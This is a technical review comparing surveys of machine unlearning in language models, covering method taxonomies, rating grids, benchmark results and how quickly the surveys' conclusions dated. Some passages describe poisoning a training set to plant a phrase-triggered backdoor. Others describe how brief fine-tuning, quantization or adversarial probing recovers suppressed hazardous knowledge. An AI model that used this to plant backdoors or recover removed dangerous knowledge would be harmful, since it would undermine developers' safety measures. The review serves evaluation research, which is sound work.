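Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. The developer freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains an adapter made of two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 (the shorter dimension of $A$ and $B$) has about 66,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

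| Survey | NPO | RMU | Task vectors | LoRA adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Improved gradient ascent | Optimisation towards random representations | Efficient fine-tuning, using LoRA | A way to save computation |
| Blanco-Justicia and colleagues | *Global weights* | *Local weights* | Local weights | *Architecture* |
| Li and colleagues | Direct fine-tuning: preference optimization | Localized modification: representation engineering | Auxiliary models | No class of their own |
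| Ren and colleagues | Gradient ascent variant, removal-intended | Suppression of representations | – | Cannot erase, because the base weights stay frozen |
| Qiu and colleagues | After training: text-based loss | After training: activation-based loss, plus a choice of layers | After training: arithmetic on weights | After training: new structure |

If the survey's comparison leaves out a method, italics show where the survey's rule would put it. The dash marks a combination the table omits.

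Readers can learn something different about NPO from each label. Its link to gradient ascent suggests a risk of collapse, which NPO delays but doesn't rule out. The label "text-based loss" indicates that NPO also trains against the irrelevant text in a forget set. "Preference optimization" describes the formula but groups NPO with refusal training by DPO, which can behave very differently.

Qiu and colleagues use RMU to argue for their own scheme. Li's category of localized modification combines RMU's loss, which disrupts activations, with its choice of three layers to update. Treating the loss and the choice of layers separately makes it easier to compare RMU with its successors. Adaptive RMU chooses layers the same way but changes the target of the loss. LUNAR also uses a loss on activations, but chooses which weights to update according to a theory of where models store facts. Qiu and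 colleagues call RMU's choice of layers "data-free", which is not quite accurate, because RMU's inventors searched for the layer that worked best, and that requires test results.

Task vectors fit Blanco-Justicia's scheme badly. The survey defines local methods as those restricted to a subset of weights, but it defines a task vector as the difference between all the parameters of two models, so subtracting one can change every weight unless the fine-tuning was itself restricted. The survey also reports that task vectors suit broad behaviours but cannot make a model forget single facts or particular passages, a limit that none of the labels in the table show.

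Ren and colleagues say that a method such as LoRA cannot erase anything while the original weights stay frozen. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues make a similar objection to EUL, which trains an extra layer for each unlearning request. They think EUL contradicts privacy law because anyone who removes the layers gets the old behaviour back.

This argument is convincing only while the adapter remains separate. A developer can also calculate $W + BA$ and release only the sum, which leaves no adapter to switch off and no original weights to inspect. The released model may still contain the knowledge, but someone has to test it to find out, as with gradient ascent. LoRA is better understood as a way to apply a loss than as a kind of unlearning, since a developer could use it with a loss such as NPO, and the result would depend on both.

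The surveys differ perhaps most widely on how to classify *Who's Harry Potter?*. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues list it under global weights, as training on generic alternatives. Liu and colleagues call it a variant of gradient ascent that uses relabelled data. Qiu and colleagues list it twice, as a distribution-based loss and as a method that does arithmetic on weights. The second listing is doubtful. As Blanco-Justicia and colleagues describe the method, Eldan and Russinovich compared the original model's predictions with those of a model given extra training on the books, to find words whose probability had risen, and then trained the original model on replacements. They did not subtract one model's weights from the other's.

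### Sorting by intention

Ren and colleagues sort methods by intent, but researchers disagree about what some methods are intended to do. Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent and NPO as removal-intended, while Yoon and colleagues, who also sort by intent, put both under suppression. Yoon and colleagues' other categories are obfuscation, knowledge editing, refusal and inference-time interventions. They put RMU and the maximum entropy method of Yuan and colleagues under obfuscation because both make the model uninformative on chosen inputs.

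The surveys seem to disagree because they judge a method's intention by different evidence. Ren and colleagues consider what its inventors hoped to achieve. Yoon and colleagues look mainly at what the training rewards, and gradient ascent and NPO reward a lower probability for certain text, whatever happens to the underlying knowledge. Yoon's approach is easier to check because anyone can read a loss function, while inventors' aims can be unclear even from the original paper. RMU's inventors, for instance, concluded that it did more than hide knowledge superficially, yet Ren and colleagues class it as suppression.

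A more serious problem is that methods may not have their intended effect. Ren and colleagues argue that gradient ascent in practice suppresses knowledge rather than removing it, so by their own account the removal-intended class contains methods that probably don't remove anything. A developer with a legal duty to delete personal data could easily read "removal-intended" as a recommendation.

Knowing what a method is intended to do still helps evaluators decide how to test it. If a developer promises only that a service will not reveal some material, evaluators can test the service's outputs, including under attack. If the developer promises that the model no longer contains the material, they also need to compare the model with a retrained one and check whether further training brings the material back. Ren and colleagues had to state what gradient ascent was supposed to do before they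 could say that it fails.

Sorting by demonstrated effect would avoid the misleading label, but few methods have had the necessary tests, and a result for one model or attack may not hold for another. Most methods would therefore be classed as "unknown". A survey could instead record each method's aim and the evidence for its effect separately. Gradient ascent would then be listed as intended for removal but not shown to achieve it.

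In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) divided the field into removal and suppression six months before Ren's survey did, but with a stricter test for removal. They count a method as removal if it retrains the model without the data, limits the retraining as SISA does, or comes with a proof that the result resembles a retrained model. They class everything else as suppression, including most methods that change a generative model's weights after training. They suggest that these methods arguably have nothing to do with unlearning and are closer to alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developers want.

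Under this rule, a method counts as suppression unless its inventor proves otherwise. Nobody has done so for gradient ascent, so it counts as suppression, and classifying it this way doesn't require knowing what happens inside the model. But the resulting class is very large and puts gradient ascent together with RMU and a simple word filter, although Bogen and colleagues do separate changes to the model from changes to the system around it.

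They also show that removal does not guarantee suppression. If a developer deletes every document containing someone's phone number and retrains the model, it could still produce the number because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Another of their examples is CommonCanvas, an image model trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, which can still draw him because he appeared in people's personal photographs. In a third example, a user gives a retrained model some public details about a person, and the model correctly infers that the person has an illness from what it learned about similar people.

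Removal does not guarantee suppression, because a model can still produce a document's contents after the document's influence has been removed. A model can also keep that influence without ever showing it in its output. A developer worried about hazardous knowledge may therefore need both removal and suppression.

### Who gets to use the word "unlearning"

Yoon and colleagues think the confusion starts with the name of the field. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting the influence of a specified dataset, so most of the methods in the surveys would need another name. They would find it reasonable to keep the broad term and add qualifiers such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning", if each qualifier also determines what counts as evidence. They object when researchers promise to delete data and then report only that the model stopped giving the reference answers.

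They also answer the objection that nobody can afford to retrain a large model for comparison. A researcher can use a substitute, such as a copy of the model saved before it saw the data, and explain what it stands in for. Without a suitable substitute, the researcher can claim only that the model doesn't disclose the material.

One of their examples shows why the stricter claim matters. An attacker can poison a training set with examples that teach a model a bad habit, such as misbehaving whenever a certain phrase appears. The model can stop repeating those examples and still fail a test for the habit. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which the forget set contained only poisoned examples, and existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the habit.

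Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, propose the opposite usage. They call deleting a specified dataset "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour. They reason that training fits a model to particular examples while learning means generalising beyond them, so the reverse processes should differ in the same way.

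Let $D_f$ be the forget set and $D_{\text{full}}$ all the training examples of the concept, including those in $D_f$. With $A$ as the training algorithm, the two goals are

$$\text{untraining: match } A(D\setminus D_f), \qquad \text{unlearning: match } A(D\setminus D_{\text{full}}).$$

The same forget set can call for very different changes under the two goals. Triantafillou and colleagues explain this with a memorisation score that Feldman proposed in 2020. For a training example with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, the score is

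$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus\{i\})}[f(x_i)=y_i].$$

The score measures how much more likely a model is to give an example's label if that example was in its training data. If a photograph of a cat is mislabelled "chair", a model trained on it might give that label 97% of the time and a model trained without it 1% of the time, for a score of 0.96. For an ordinary, correctly labelled cat, the figures might be 99% and 98%, giving a score of 0.01.

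If the forget set contains a few ordinary cats, untraining them should leave the model almost unchanged, because a model retrained without them would still recognise them. But to unlearn cats, the developer would have to change the model a great deal.

This distinction also shows a limit of TOFU. Its forget set contains every question about the chosen authors, and the model has no other source of information about them. Untraining the questions and unlearning the authors are therefore the same task, so a good score doesn't show which of the two a method would achieve elsewhere. WMDP's forget set is only a sample of the unwanted subject, so a method could do well on TOFU and fail on WMDP because it doesn't generalise beyond its forget set.

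Triantafillou and colleagues apply the same question to NPO. They cite an experiment in which models trained with gradient ascent or NPO stopped giving the exact answer but still gave paraphrases of it. This is clearly a failure if the aim was to unlearn the fact, but it may not be if the aim was only to untrain a particular piece of text. They say researchers haven't established which of these aims NPO is meant for.

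The two position papers use different terms, but both argue that authors should state their goal, and both use retraining as the standard for deleting a specified dataset. They disagree mainly about removing concepts. Triantafillou and colleagues think that removing a concept can have an objective target, which is a model trained without any example of it. Yoon and colleagues regard it as a matter of policy, because somebody has to decide what the concept includes.

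Triantafillou and colleagues partly concede this point. They accept that developers often cannot list every example of a concept, that a sample doesn't determine which concept it represents, and that some general abilities have no natural set of examples to remove. Someone would have to decide, for instance, whether $D_{\text{full}}$ for Harry Potter includes a newspaper article that mentions Quidditch. Once someone has made that policy choice, the definition gives a clear target, which an instruction to "forget harmful knowledge" does not.

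Even familiar requests are hard to categorize. Triantafillou and colleagues treat privacy requests, in which a person asks a company to delete particular records, as untraining. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues argue that a model should forget personal information as a concept. Otherwise, a model trained to forget the words "born in Paris" might still reveal that someone was born in "the city of light". For copyright, they think it is enough to stop the model reproducing the exact text. By that standard, Eldan and Russinovich attempted more than copyright law requires when they tried to remove everything about Harry Potter. Triantafillou and colleagues nevertheless cite the same experiment as an example of untraining.

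Blanco-Justicia and colleagues distinguish unlearning requests by whether they target items, concepts, classes or tasks, and Qiu and colleagues separate requests about particular texts from requests about whole entities, such as a person or a book. But none of the five surveys sorts methods mainly by target, so a taxonomy can group two methods together even though success would mean something different for each.

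## How the surveys rank methods and whether experiments agree

Two of the five main surveys rate how well unlearning methods work in a grid, and their ratings differ for several of the same methods. The other three state preferences in their text. Experiments that compare methods side by side support some of these judgements, but the ranking often changes with the test.

### Ten kinds of method, three ratings each

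Li and colleagues rate ten kinds of method as high, medium or low on three qualities. The examples in the second column come from their descriptions of each kind.

| Kind of method | Example | Utility | Robust forgetting | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling-based fine-tuning | *Who's Harry Potter?* | Low | Medium | High |
| Gradient ascent | Jang's method | Low | High | High |
| Preference optimization | NPO | High | Medium | High |
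| Reinforcement learning | Quark | High | Medium | High |
| Representation engineering | RMU | High | Medium | Medium |
| Locate-then-unlearn | WAGLE | High | High | Medium |
| Contrastive decoding | ULD | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Task vectors | Subtracting a toxic model | Low | Medium | Low |
| Knowledge distillation | RKLD | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Input/output-based | ECO | High | Low | High |

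The survey ran no experiments and gives no criteria for its three rating levels. A reader cannot tell whether "high" utility allows a loss of one point or ten on a general test, or which models and benchmarks the ratings refer to. Its table omits several kinds of method, including SISA and the second-order methods that other surveys discuss.

The efficiency column follows the survey's taxonomy exactly. All four kinds of direct fine-tuning are rated "high", both kinds of localised modification "medium", all three kinds that use an auxiliary model "low", and input/output methods "high". Measured compute would be unlikely to group so neatly. For instance, RMU computes its loss at an early layer, so the later layers need not run during training, and it updates only three layers. Each training step should therefore take less compute than a step of gradient ascent on the whole model, yet RMU has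 the lower rating. Qiu and colleagues even describe computing the loss at the output as inefficient in many cases, and give this as a reason for methods that work on activations.

The column also seems to mix the computation needed to prepare a method with the computation needed to run it. The "low" rating for ULD makes sense if the column counts computation at run time, but then in-context unlearning should not be rated "high". RKLD is also rated "low", although it needs its helper only during training.

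Seven of the ten methods are rated "medium" for robust forgetting, so that rating hardly separates them. The table also lists preference optimization and reinforcement learning as highly efficient, but Li and colleagues write in the text that both combine high utility with "moderate forgetting and efficiency".

### Gradient ascent's high mark for robustness

Li and colleagues write that gradient ascent "excels in robustly forgetting target data". Two sections later, they explain that adversarial evaluation distinguishes real forgetting from suppression, and they review studies in which forgotten material came back after researchers trained the model further on harmless, loosely related text, stored its weights less precisely, or removed some neurons. The survey also cites the RWKU benchmark's finding that many unlearning methods failed under membership inference attacks.

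None of this appears in the ratings. In its account of gradient ascent, the survey cites no test in which the forgetting survived an attack, and the only weakness it mentions is damage to the model's output.

The two ratings may be accurate for plain gradient ascent, which can leave a model too damaged to leak much. Adding a retain loss keeps the model more usable, but the forgotten material can return, as the compression experiments below show. A developer would be much more likely to release the version trained with a retain loss.

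### A second grid with different answers

*Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* also has a grid, which rates 22 individual methods on how much utility they keep and how much computation they need. The grid has no column for robustness. The closest thing is the guarantee, which depends on where in the model the method acts. The table compares the grid's ratings for six of these methods with Li and colleagues' ratings for the same kinds of method.

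| Method in Blanco-Justicia's grid | Utility: Li | Utility: Blanco-Justicia | Efficiency: Li | Cost: Blanco-Justicia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Low | Medium to low | High | Medium |
| *Who's Harry Potter?* | Low | High to medium | High | High |
| Quark | High | High | High | "Significant" |
| Task vectors | Low | High to medium | Low | High |
| DEPN | High | Medium to low | Medium | Medium |
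| KGA (knowledge distillation) | Medium | Medium to low | Low | High |

The two grids roughly agree on the utility of gradient ascent and the cost of distillation, but they are nearly opposite on the utility of relabelling, task vectors and DEPN, and on the cost of Quark.

The evidence on Quark's compute requirements favours Blanco-Justicia and colleagues. They report that most of the methods with published running times took minutes or hours, while Quark took more than a day. They warn that the papers used different hardware and models, but only a very large difference in hardware would place Quark among the methods that need the least compute.

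The disagreement over DEPN arises partly because one rating covers a group of methods and another covers DEPN alone. DEPN switches off neurons, and Blanco-Justicia and colleagues note that utility drops significantly as the forget set grows, because it has to switch off more of them. WAGLE, in the same group, selects weights and then trains them with another method, so it need not share that problem, and a single rating for both would be misleading.

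The older grid also has inconsistencies. It rates the cost of *Who's Harry Potter?* as high, although the survey reports that the unlearning took about one hour of fine-tuning on a single graphics processor. The rating may include the work of preparing replacement text with GPT-4. The grid also gives SISA a slightly lower utility rating than SISA-A, a version that trains only small added modules, although SISA was more accurate in the survey's own figures. SISA averaged 83.3% accuracy and took 1,733 seconds, while SISA-A averaged 80.7% and took 146 seconds, about a twelfth of the time. This is one of the few places where either survey reports utility and running time from the same experiment, but the experiment used text classification with BERT and did not test forgetting.

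Blanco-Justicia and colleagues conclude that the variety of datasets, models and measures makes it "impossible to fairly compare methods". In the studies they reviewed, unlearning usually reduced model utility by between 1% and 5%, and occasionally by up to 20%. If most methods fall within four points of one another on different tests, a three-level rating could easily reflect the choice of test.

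### Preferences in the other surveys

Liu and colleagues favour methods that first locate the relevant weights. They expect these to be cheaper, to damage the model less and to show where in the model the forgetting took place. They also think researchers have underestimated influence functions, which estimate how a model's weights $\theta$ would change if one training example $z$ were missing:

$$\theta_{\text{without } z} \approx \theta + \frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

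Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the loss on example $z$, and $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. The formula is attractive because it directly approximates the retrained model. But for a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian has about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, so nobody can compute or invert it exactly. Researchers use rough approximations instead, which make the formula less accurate.

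Liu and colleagues propose reducing the errors by applying influence functions only to the located weights. They also cite an experiment in which second-order optimisation, which uses an approximate Hessian to set the size of each step, worked better for unlearning than ordinary training. Jinghan Jia led that experiment and co-wrote the survey. Ren and colleagues agree that second-order updates can be more precise and stable, but they class these methods as variants of gradient ascent and doubt that gradient ascent removes knowledge.

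Blanco-Justicia and colleagues also hope for local changes to weights, if future models consist of separate modules whose knowledge developers can update individually. Their grid is less encouraging, since DEPN is among the lower-rated methods for utility. They also cite Patil and colleagues, who extracted "deleted" facts from a model's internal states after its weights had been edited.

Ren and colleagues take nearly the opposite position. They think that true removal often requires changing all of a model's parameters, which is hard to do at scale and may harm utility, so they call suppression more pragmatic. They also write that methods acting on the input preserve utility best because the weights stay the same. They infer this from how the methods work, but there are exceptions, because changing the prompt can also change a model's answers to unrelated questions. For example, a fixed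 instruction to forget Harry Potter lowered Llama-2-7B's score on a common-sense test to below chance.

Qiu and colleagues describe what each family of methods is good for instead of ranking them overall. They recommend SISA for verifiable guarantees, reinforcement learning for generalising to unseen questions, and inference-time methods for quick setup on many kinds of model. They consider added modules best when unlearning requests keep arriving, because each request can have its own parameters.

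This is more useful than a grid to readers who know what they need, but it doesn't show how much better one family of methods is than another. Qiu and colleagues write elsewhere that current methods are not ready for a long sequence of unlearning requests, so calling added modules "best" may mean only that the alternatives are worse.

All five surveys report that gradient ascent can damage a model, and none describes filtering as secure. They disagree most about localisation. Liu's, Li's and Blanco-Justicia's groups favour it, but Ren and colleagues, writing after researchers found that randomly chosen weights worked as well as localised ones, question its main assumption.

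### The order changes with the test

An experiment can settle such disagreements only if it tests the methods on the same model with the same measures. Several of the experiments already described did this, and a 2025 competition added another comparison.

| Comparison | Model | Measure | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, TOFU (10% task) | Llama-2-7B | Forget quality | SimNPO, NPO, gradient difference |
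| Fan and colleagues, WMDP | Zephyr-7B | Biology accuracy | NPO and SimNPO tied, RMU |
| The same models | Zephyr-7B | General knowledge kept | RMU, SimNPO, NPO |
| Yuan and colleagues, real people | Llama-3-8B | Forget efficacy | Maximum entropy, gradient difference, NPO |
| SemEval-2025 Task 4 | OLMo-7B | Average of three scores | Gradient difference, merged NPO models |

NPO clearly beats gradient difference on invented authors but loses to it on real people. On the same WMDP models, RMU ranks last of three methods on forgetting and first on general knowledge. No single rating for "preference optimization" or "representation engineering" could fit all of these results.

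*SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes an unlearning task at SemEval, an annual series of competitions in language technology. The organisers trained OLMo models on invented stories, invented biographies with private details, and real documents. Teams then had to remove part of this material from the models. The final score averaged three numbers between 0 and 1. The first combined tests of forgetting and retention, the second measured resistance to a membership inference attack, and the third was accuracy on MMLU.

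| Team | Forgetting and retention | Membership inference | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA (first) | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| ZJUKLAB (second) | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

The second team led on two of the three measures and would have won by about 0.71 to 0.64 without the membership inference score. Its system combined two models unlearned with NPO, one that had forgotten too much and one too little. The combination did very well on the direct questions but left statistical signs that revealed the forget set. Researchers disagree about how far to trust membership inference on language models, so they could reasonably dispute the result.

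The winning team used gradient difference, one of the weakest baselines on TOFU. The team split the forget set into small chunks, mixed each with retain examples, and trained only low-rank adapters in part of the network. The result shows that careful tuning can matter more than the choice between gradient difference and NPO, and the wide range of published scores for NPO on WMDP also suggests this. The competition does not show that gradient difference is the better method, because it compared teams as well as methods.

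The forget set can also change the result. Qiu and colleagues describe a study by Baluta and colleagues, who found that forgetting text unlike the rest of the training data takes more gradient ascent than forgetting similar text, but damages the model's utility less. A method may therefore look slower and less damaging when tested on unusual text than on ordinary prose.

### Larger comparisons

In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Chongyu Fan and colleagues (2025) compared twelve methods on WMDP. They sorted the methods into three families: those that push the model away from its old answers (such as NPO), those that disrupt its activations (such as RMU), and those that train it to refuse. They tested the models with open questions as well as the usual multiple-choice ones. Multiple-choice accuracy often overstated success, because it measures which letter a model prefers and is a poor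 guide to what the model writes. The open questions also showed a trade-off between forgetting and utility across the families.

This matters for the surveys because, when most of them appeared, the main evidence for RMU was its multiple-choice scores on WMDP. A high utility rating based on MMLU has the same weakness, since MMLU is also multiple choice and a model can choose the right letter but still write poor answers.

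*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) tests the measures themselves. It puts many methods and 16 evaluations for TOFU, MUSE and WMDP into one software framework, so that differences in code no longer affect a comparison. The researchers tested each measure on models known to have learned the target facts and on models known not to have. A faithful measure should separate the two groups. If a measure cannot, a better score on it is no reason to rank a method higher. The researchers also checked whether each measure gave stable results after compression or further training.

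In *Editing as Unlearning*, Zexi Li and colleagues (2025) compared knowledge editing with dedicated unlearning methods. Knowledge editing replaces one fact in a model with another, for example when a country elects a new president. The researchers used it for unlearning by making a refusal the new answer. Two editing methods, WISE and AlphaEdit, were strong baselines, especially for unlearning knowledge from pretraining, and were good at producing natural refusals.

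AlphaEdit did far worse than SimNPO in the *LACUNA* experiments, which measured how much of each forgotten detail a model could still predict. This does not necessarily conflict with the findings of Zexi Li and colleagues, who mainly examined models' answers. A model can refuse a question while still assigning a high probability to each part of the true answer. WISE raises a similar doubt because it stores its edits in a separate copy of some weights and leaves the originals in place. That may be enough for a hosted service, but with released weights it has the same weakness as added modules, which users can switch off.

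### What compression brings back

Developers often compress a finished model by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. This could restore unlearned content even if nobody is trying to recover it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* examined how ordinary quantization affects models unlearned with gradient ascent and NPO on MUSE's news and book collections.

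Models trained to forget using methods with a retain term kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% after compression to 4 bits. For gradient ascent with a KL penalty, the share rose from about 13% to about 89% on the books data.

Compression to 4 bits can erase the small changes unlearning makes, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Suppose a group of weights lies between −0.8 and 0.8, so that the available values are roughly 0.1 apart. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33, compression rounds both numbers to 0.3 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, the values are only about 0.006 apart, so the two weights stay different. The paper found 8-bit compression much less harmful to unlearning.

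Retain terms make the problem worse because they encourage small weight changes. Developers also choose low learning rates to protect utility, which keeps the new weights close to the old ones. The settings that give a method a high utility rating can therefore make its forgetting fragile, and a survey that rates utility and forgetting separately obscures this connection. Li and colleagues' ratings of "high" for gradient ascent and "medium" for preference optimization also do not describe how the usable versions respond to compression, which reversed most of the forgetting in both.

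The paper's remedy, SURE, uses a larger learning rate so that the changes survive rounding, and limits the damage by updating only selected parts of the model. Qiu and colleagues list it among localisation methods because it selects those parts by the size of their forget-set gradients. Its success would not prove that the gradients locate the stored knowledge, because the larger changes could explain it.

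### What further training brings back

Training an unlearned model further to adapt it to a new task can also restore forgotten material. The outcome depends on the method, the data and how researchers define recovery.

| Method | Study | Outcome after further training |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | Łucki and colleagues | Most hazardous capability returned |
| Several methods, pretrained facts | Deeb and Roger | 88% of the original accuracy returned |
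| NPO and SimNPO | Fan and colleagues | Forget quality fell faster for NPO |
| NPO, small GPT-2 models | *Sleeping Secrets* | Almost nothing more returned |
| MemFlex and AlphaEdit | *LACUNA* | Many email addresses leaked |

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) found in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a very small amount of training on unrelated text restored most of the hazardous knowledge RMU had suppressed. The unrelated text could not have taught the model these facts, so the model must have kept them. This is much stronger evidence against removal than an attack that supplies part of the answer, and it suggests that even a "medium" rating is too high for RMU.

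Deeb and Roger (2024) used a similar control in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They tested the models on facts that were not in the further training data and could not be inferred from it. For facts learned in pretraining, the models regained 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. Some of the other studies trained on part of the forget set itself, so a lower forget quality afterwards may partly reflect facts the model relearned.

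The GPT-2 result is less reassuring than it looks, because most of the target material was already recoverable from one of the two models, so there was little forgetting to lose in that model.

The kind of further training also matters. Chongyu Fan and colleagues found that a method could be much more vulnerable to one kind of training than another, depending on whether the training covered the forgotten subject or something else. Training on the forgotten subject resembles a deliberate attempt to recover the material, while training on something else happens whenever a customer adapts a model. A method may therefore need separate robustness ratings for attacks and ordinary use, but neither grid includes both.

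## How quickly the surveys' conclusions dated

A survey's conclusions can become outdated in three ways. Researchers may publish a method that the survey doesn't cover, an experiment may contradict one of its judgements, or a fact it relies on, such as a law, may change. In unlearning research, all three have happened within months. But contrary evidence was often available before the survey came out, so the field's speed only partly explains why conclusions dated.

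### Eight conclusions and their dates

The table counts from the month in which each survey first went online. A negative number means that the contrary evidence came first.

| Conclusion | Survey | What changed it | Interval, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning lacks standardised test material | Liu and colleagues, February 2024 | WMDP, March 2024 | 1 |
| Localisation promises cheaper and better forgetting | Liu and colleagues, February 2024 | Randomly chosen weights did as well, May 2025 | 15 |
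| Comprehensive surveys covering language models are lacking | Yi Xu, April 2024 | The survey by Sijia Liu's group, February 2024 | −2 |
| No comprehensive survey has organised the field | Li, Geng and colleagues, February 2025 | Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, April 2024 | −10 |
| Gradient ascent forgets robustly | Li, Geng and colleagues, February 2025 | Compression brought knowledge back, October 2024 | −4 |
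| Methods like RMU are moderately robust | Li, Geng and colleagues, February 2025 | Brief further training undid RMU, September 2024 | −5 |
| Preference optimization preserves utility well | Li, Geng and colleagues, February 2025 | NPO cost 15 points on MMLU, October 2024 | −4 |
| A US executive order supports the case for unlearning | Ren and colleagues, June 2025 | The president revoked the order, January 2025 | −5 |

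Six of the eight conclusions already had evidence against them when they were published. This section includes only conclusions that something contradicted, so that proportion doesn't estimate how often surveys are wrong. The dates also understate how outdated the conclusions of Li, Geng and colleagues were, because their May 2025 revision still contained all four.

Li, Geng and colleagues describe the contrary evidence on gradient ascent in their own survey, so they knew of it when they wrote. For other conclusions, a gap of four or five months might only mean that the authors had already finished writing.

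The first row shows only a partial contradiction. WMDP gave researchers a shared forget set and test for hazardous knowledge, but nothing for privacy or copyright. Liu and colleagues had also included TOFU in their first version, so they knew standard tests were being developed.

The surveys' conclusions about localisation held up longest, although a 2023 paper by Hase and colleagues had already given reason to doubt them. The first version of Liu and colleagues' survey cites that paper in a list of methods that change weights, but not in its discussion of localisation.

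### Claims to be first

A survey's claim to be the first does not become false when later work appears, but it does depend on what counts as a survey. Liu and colleagues claimed that theirs was the first. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) gives Blanco-Justicia and colleagues credit for the first comprehensive survey, which they posted two months after Liu and colleagues posted theirs. Shankar and colleagues may have chosen it for its detailed taxonomy and coverage of benchmarks, which they mention in the same sentence.

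The claim that no comprehensive survey exists is easier to test. It was false when Li, Geng and colleagues made it, and versions of it keep appearing. In March 2026, Tu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* that the literature lacked a comprehensive review of the technical challenges of deploying unlearning in language models. Their table of representative surveys has four entries and omits Blanco-Justicia's, Geng's, Ren's and Qiu's, although Ren and colleagues had given a section to obstacles to deployment nine months earlier. The claim may be defensible as worded, since a section is not a whole survey.

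### An order that no longer applied

Ren and colleagues begin their legal background with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. They write that the order emphasises "disassociability", the ability to separate personal data from its influence on computation, and that this aligns directly with the aims of unlearning. They describe the order in the present tense as one of the laws that motivate the field, although President Trump had revoked it five months before they posted the survey.

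The mistake does limited damage because Ren and colleagues also rely on two laws that don't depend on American policy. These are the GDPR's right to erasure and Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to comply with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. But the mistake, which one search would have caught, would mislead a reader who wanted to know what US law requires.

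### What a revision repaired

Liu and colleagues revised their survey several times, so its versions show what changed in ten months. The February 2024 version came out before RMU and NPO, the methods that later papers most often used as baselines. By December, the survey covered NPO and WMDP, and the number of earlier studies in its table had grown from 15 to 22.

The evidence on robustness improved most. The first version warned that later fine-tuning could bring unwanted behaviour back, but it drew mainly on research into safety training, where a little fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals. The December version cited direct evidence that unlearning can fail under further training, jailbreak prompts and compression. It also added MUSE and a discussion of continual unlearning, in which requests keep arriving.

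A later version dropped the claim that unlearning examples in successive groups works better than unlearning them all at once. The first version had supported it with experiments by Jang's team and by Chen and Yang, but had also warned that repeated editing can damage a model's general abilities, and called the question unresolved. Dropping the claim was sensible, because Jang's team had tested only four successive groups of 32 passages, and a company might receive unlearning requests for years.

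The revision kept both the promise of localisation and the claim to be first. It could not cover the experiment with random weights, which appeared five months later.

*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the survey in February 2025, 12 months after the first preprint and two months after the last revision. The text was therefore fairly current, but three months later its main recommendation on methods was in doubt. The survey by Blanco-Justicia and colleagues appeared in *Artificial Intelligence Review* at least eight months after its preprint. In this field, the date of a survey's last revision is a better guide to how current it is than the journal's publication date. Tu and colleagues list a survey by "Liu et al.", probably the one in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, under 2025, which makes its original argument look a year newer than it is.

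### Warnings lasted longer than ratings

The advice in the early surveys has dated much less than their scores. Liu and colleagues asked for adversarial tests in February 2024, when few papers included any. They wanted evaluators to rephrase questions, ask multi-step reasoning questions and retest the model after fine-tuning. Every later survey of any size has had to address such tests.

They also complained that researchers seldom define the scope of what a model should forget. Setting that scope requires deciding which facts imply which others, which they called an unsolved problem. It remains unsolved, as Lizzo and Heck list the boundaries of forgetting among the open problems of January 2026, and two position papers from that year argue over which tasks should be called "unlearning".

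Later evidence supported a smaller warning from Liu and colleagues that unlearning with English examples might not carry over to other languages. Lizzo and Heck cite a 2025 study by Lu and Koehn, which found that removing information in one language generally does not remove it in others. A developer who tests only in English could therefore miss that the material is still easy to recover in another language.

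The surveys were also right that gradient ascent can wreck a model. Shankar and colleagues cite an especially bad case from Pang and colleagues, in which OPT-2.7B reached a perplexity of around $10^{71}$ on the Harry Potter benchmark. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a model that guessed evenly among OPT's roughly 50,000 tokens would score about 50,000.

The advice to test harder or define the task more carefully has lasted partly because, unlike a rating, it cannot be overturned by one good experiment. Still, anyone who took the call for adversarial tests seriously would have had reason to doubt the table's two robustness ratings, for gradient ascent and for methods like RMU.

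### The surveys of 2026

Lizzo and Heck posted the first of the 2026 surveys in January. Their account of methods does not include RMU or any other form of representation misdirection, although RMU was then 22 months old and they discuss WMDP, the benchmark released with it. By this measure, their survey was less current than Ren's, which appeared seven months earlier.

They plot several methods on one benchmark, which most earlier surveys did not do. On all three TOFU tasks, gradient ascent, gradient difference, the KL version and preference optimization with refusals fell below their threshold for forgetting. NPO passed on all three, but its utility dropped sharply as the forget set grew, which is further evidence against a "high" utility rating for the whole family. FLAT, which trains the model to favour a template response over the forget-set answer, kept its utility and just missed the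 threshold.

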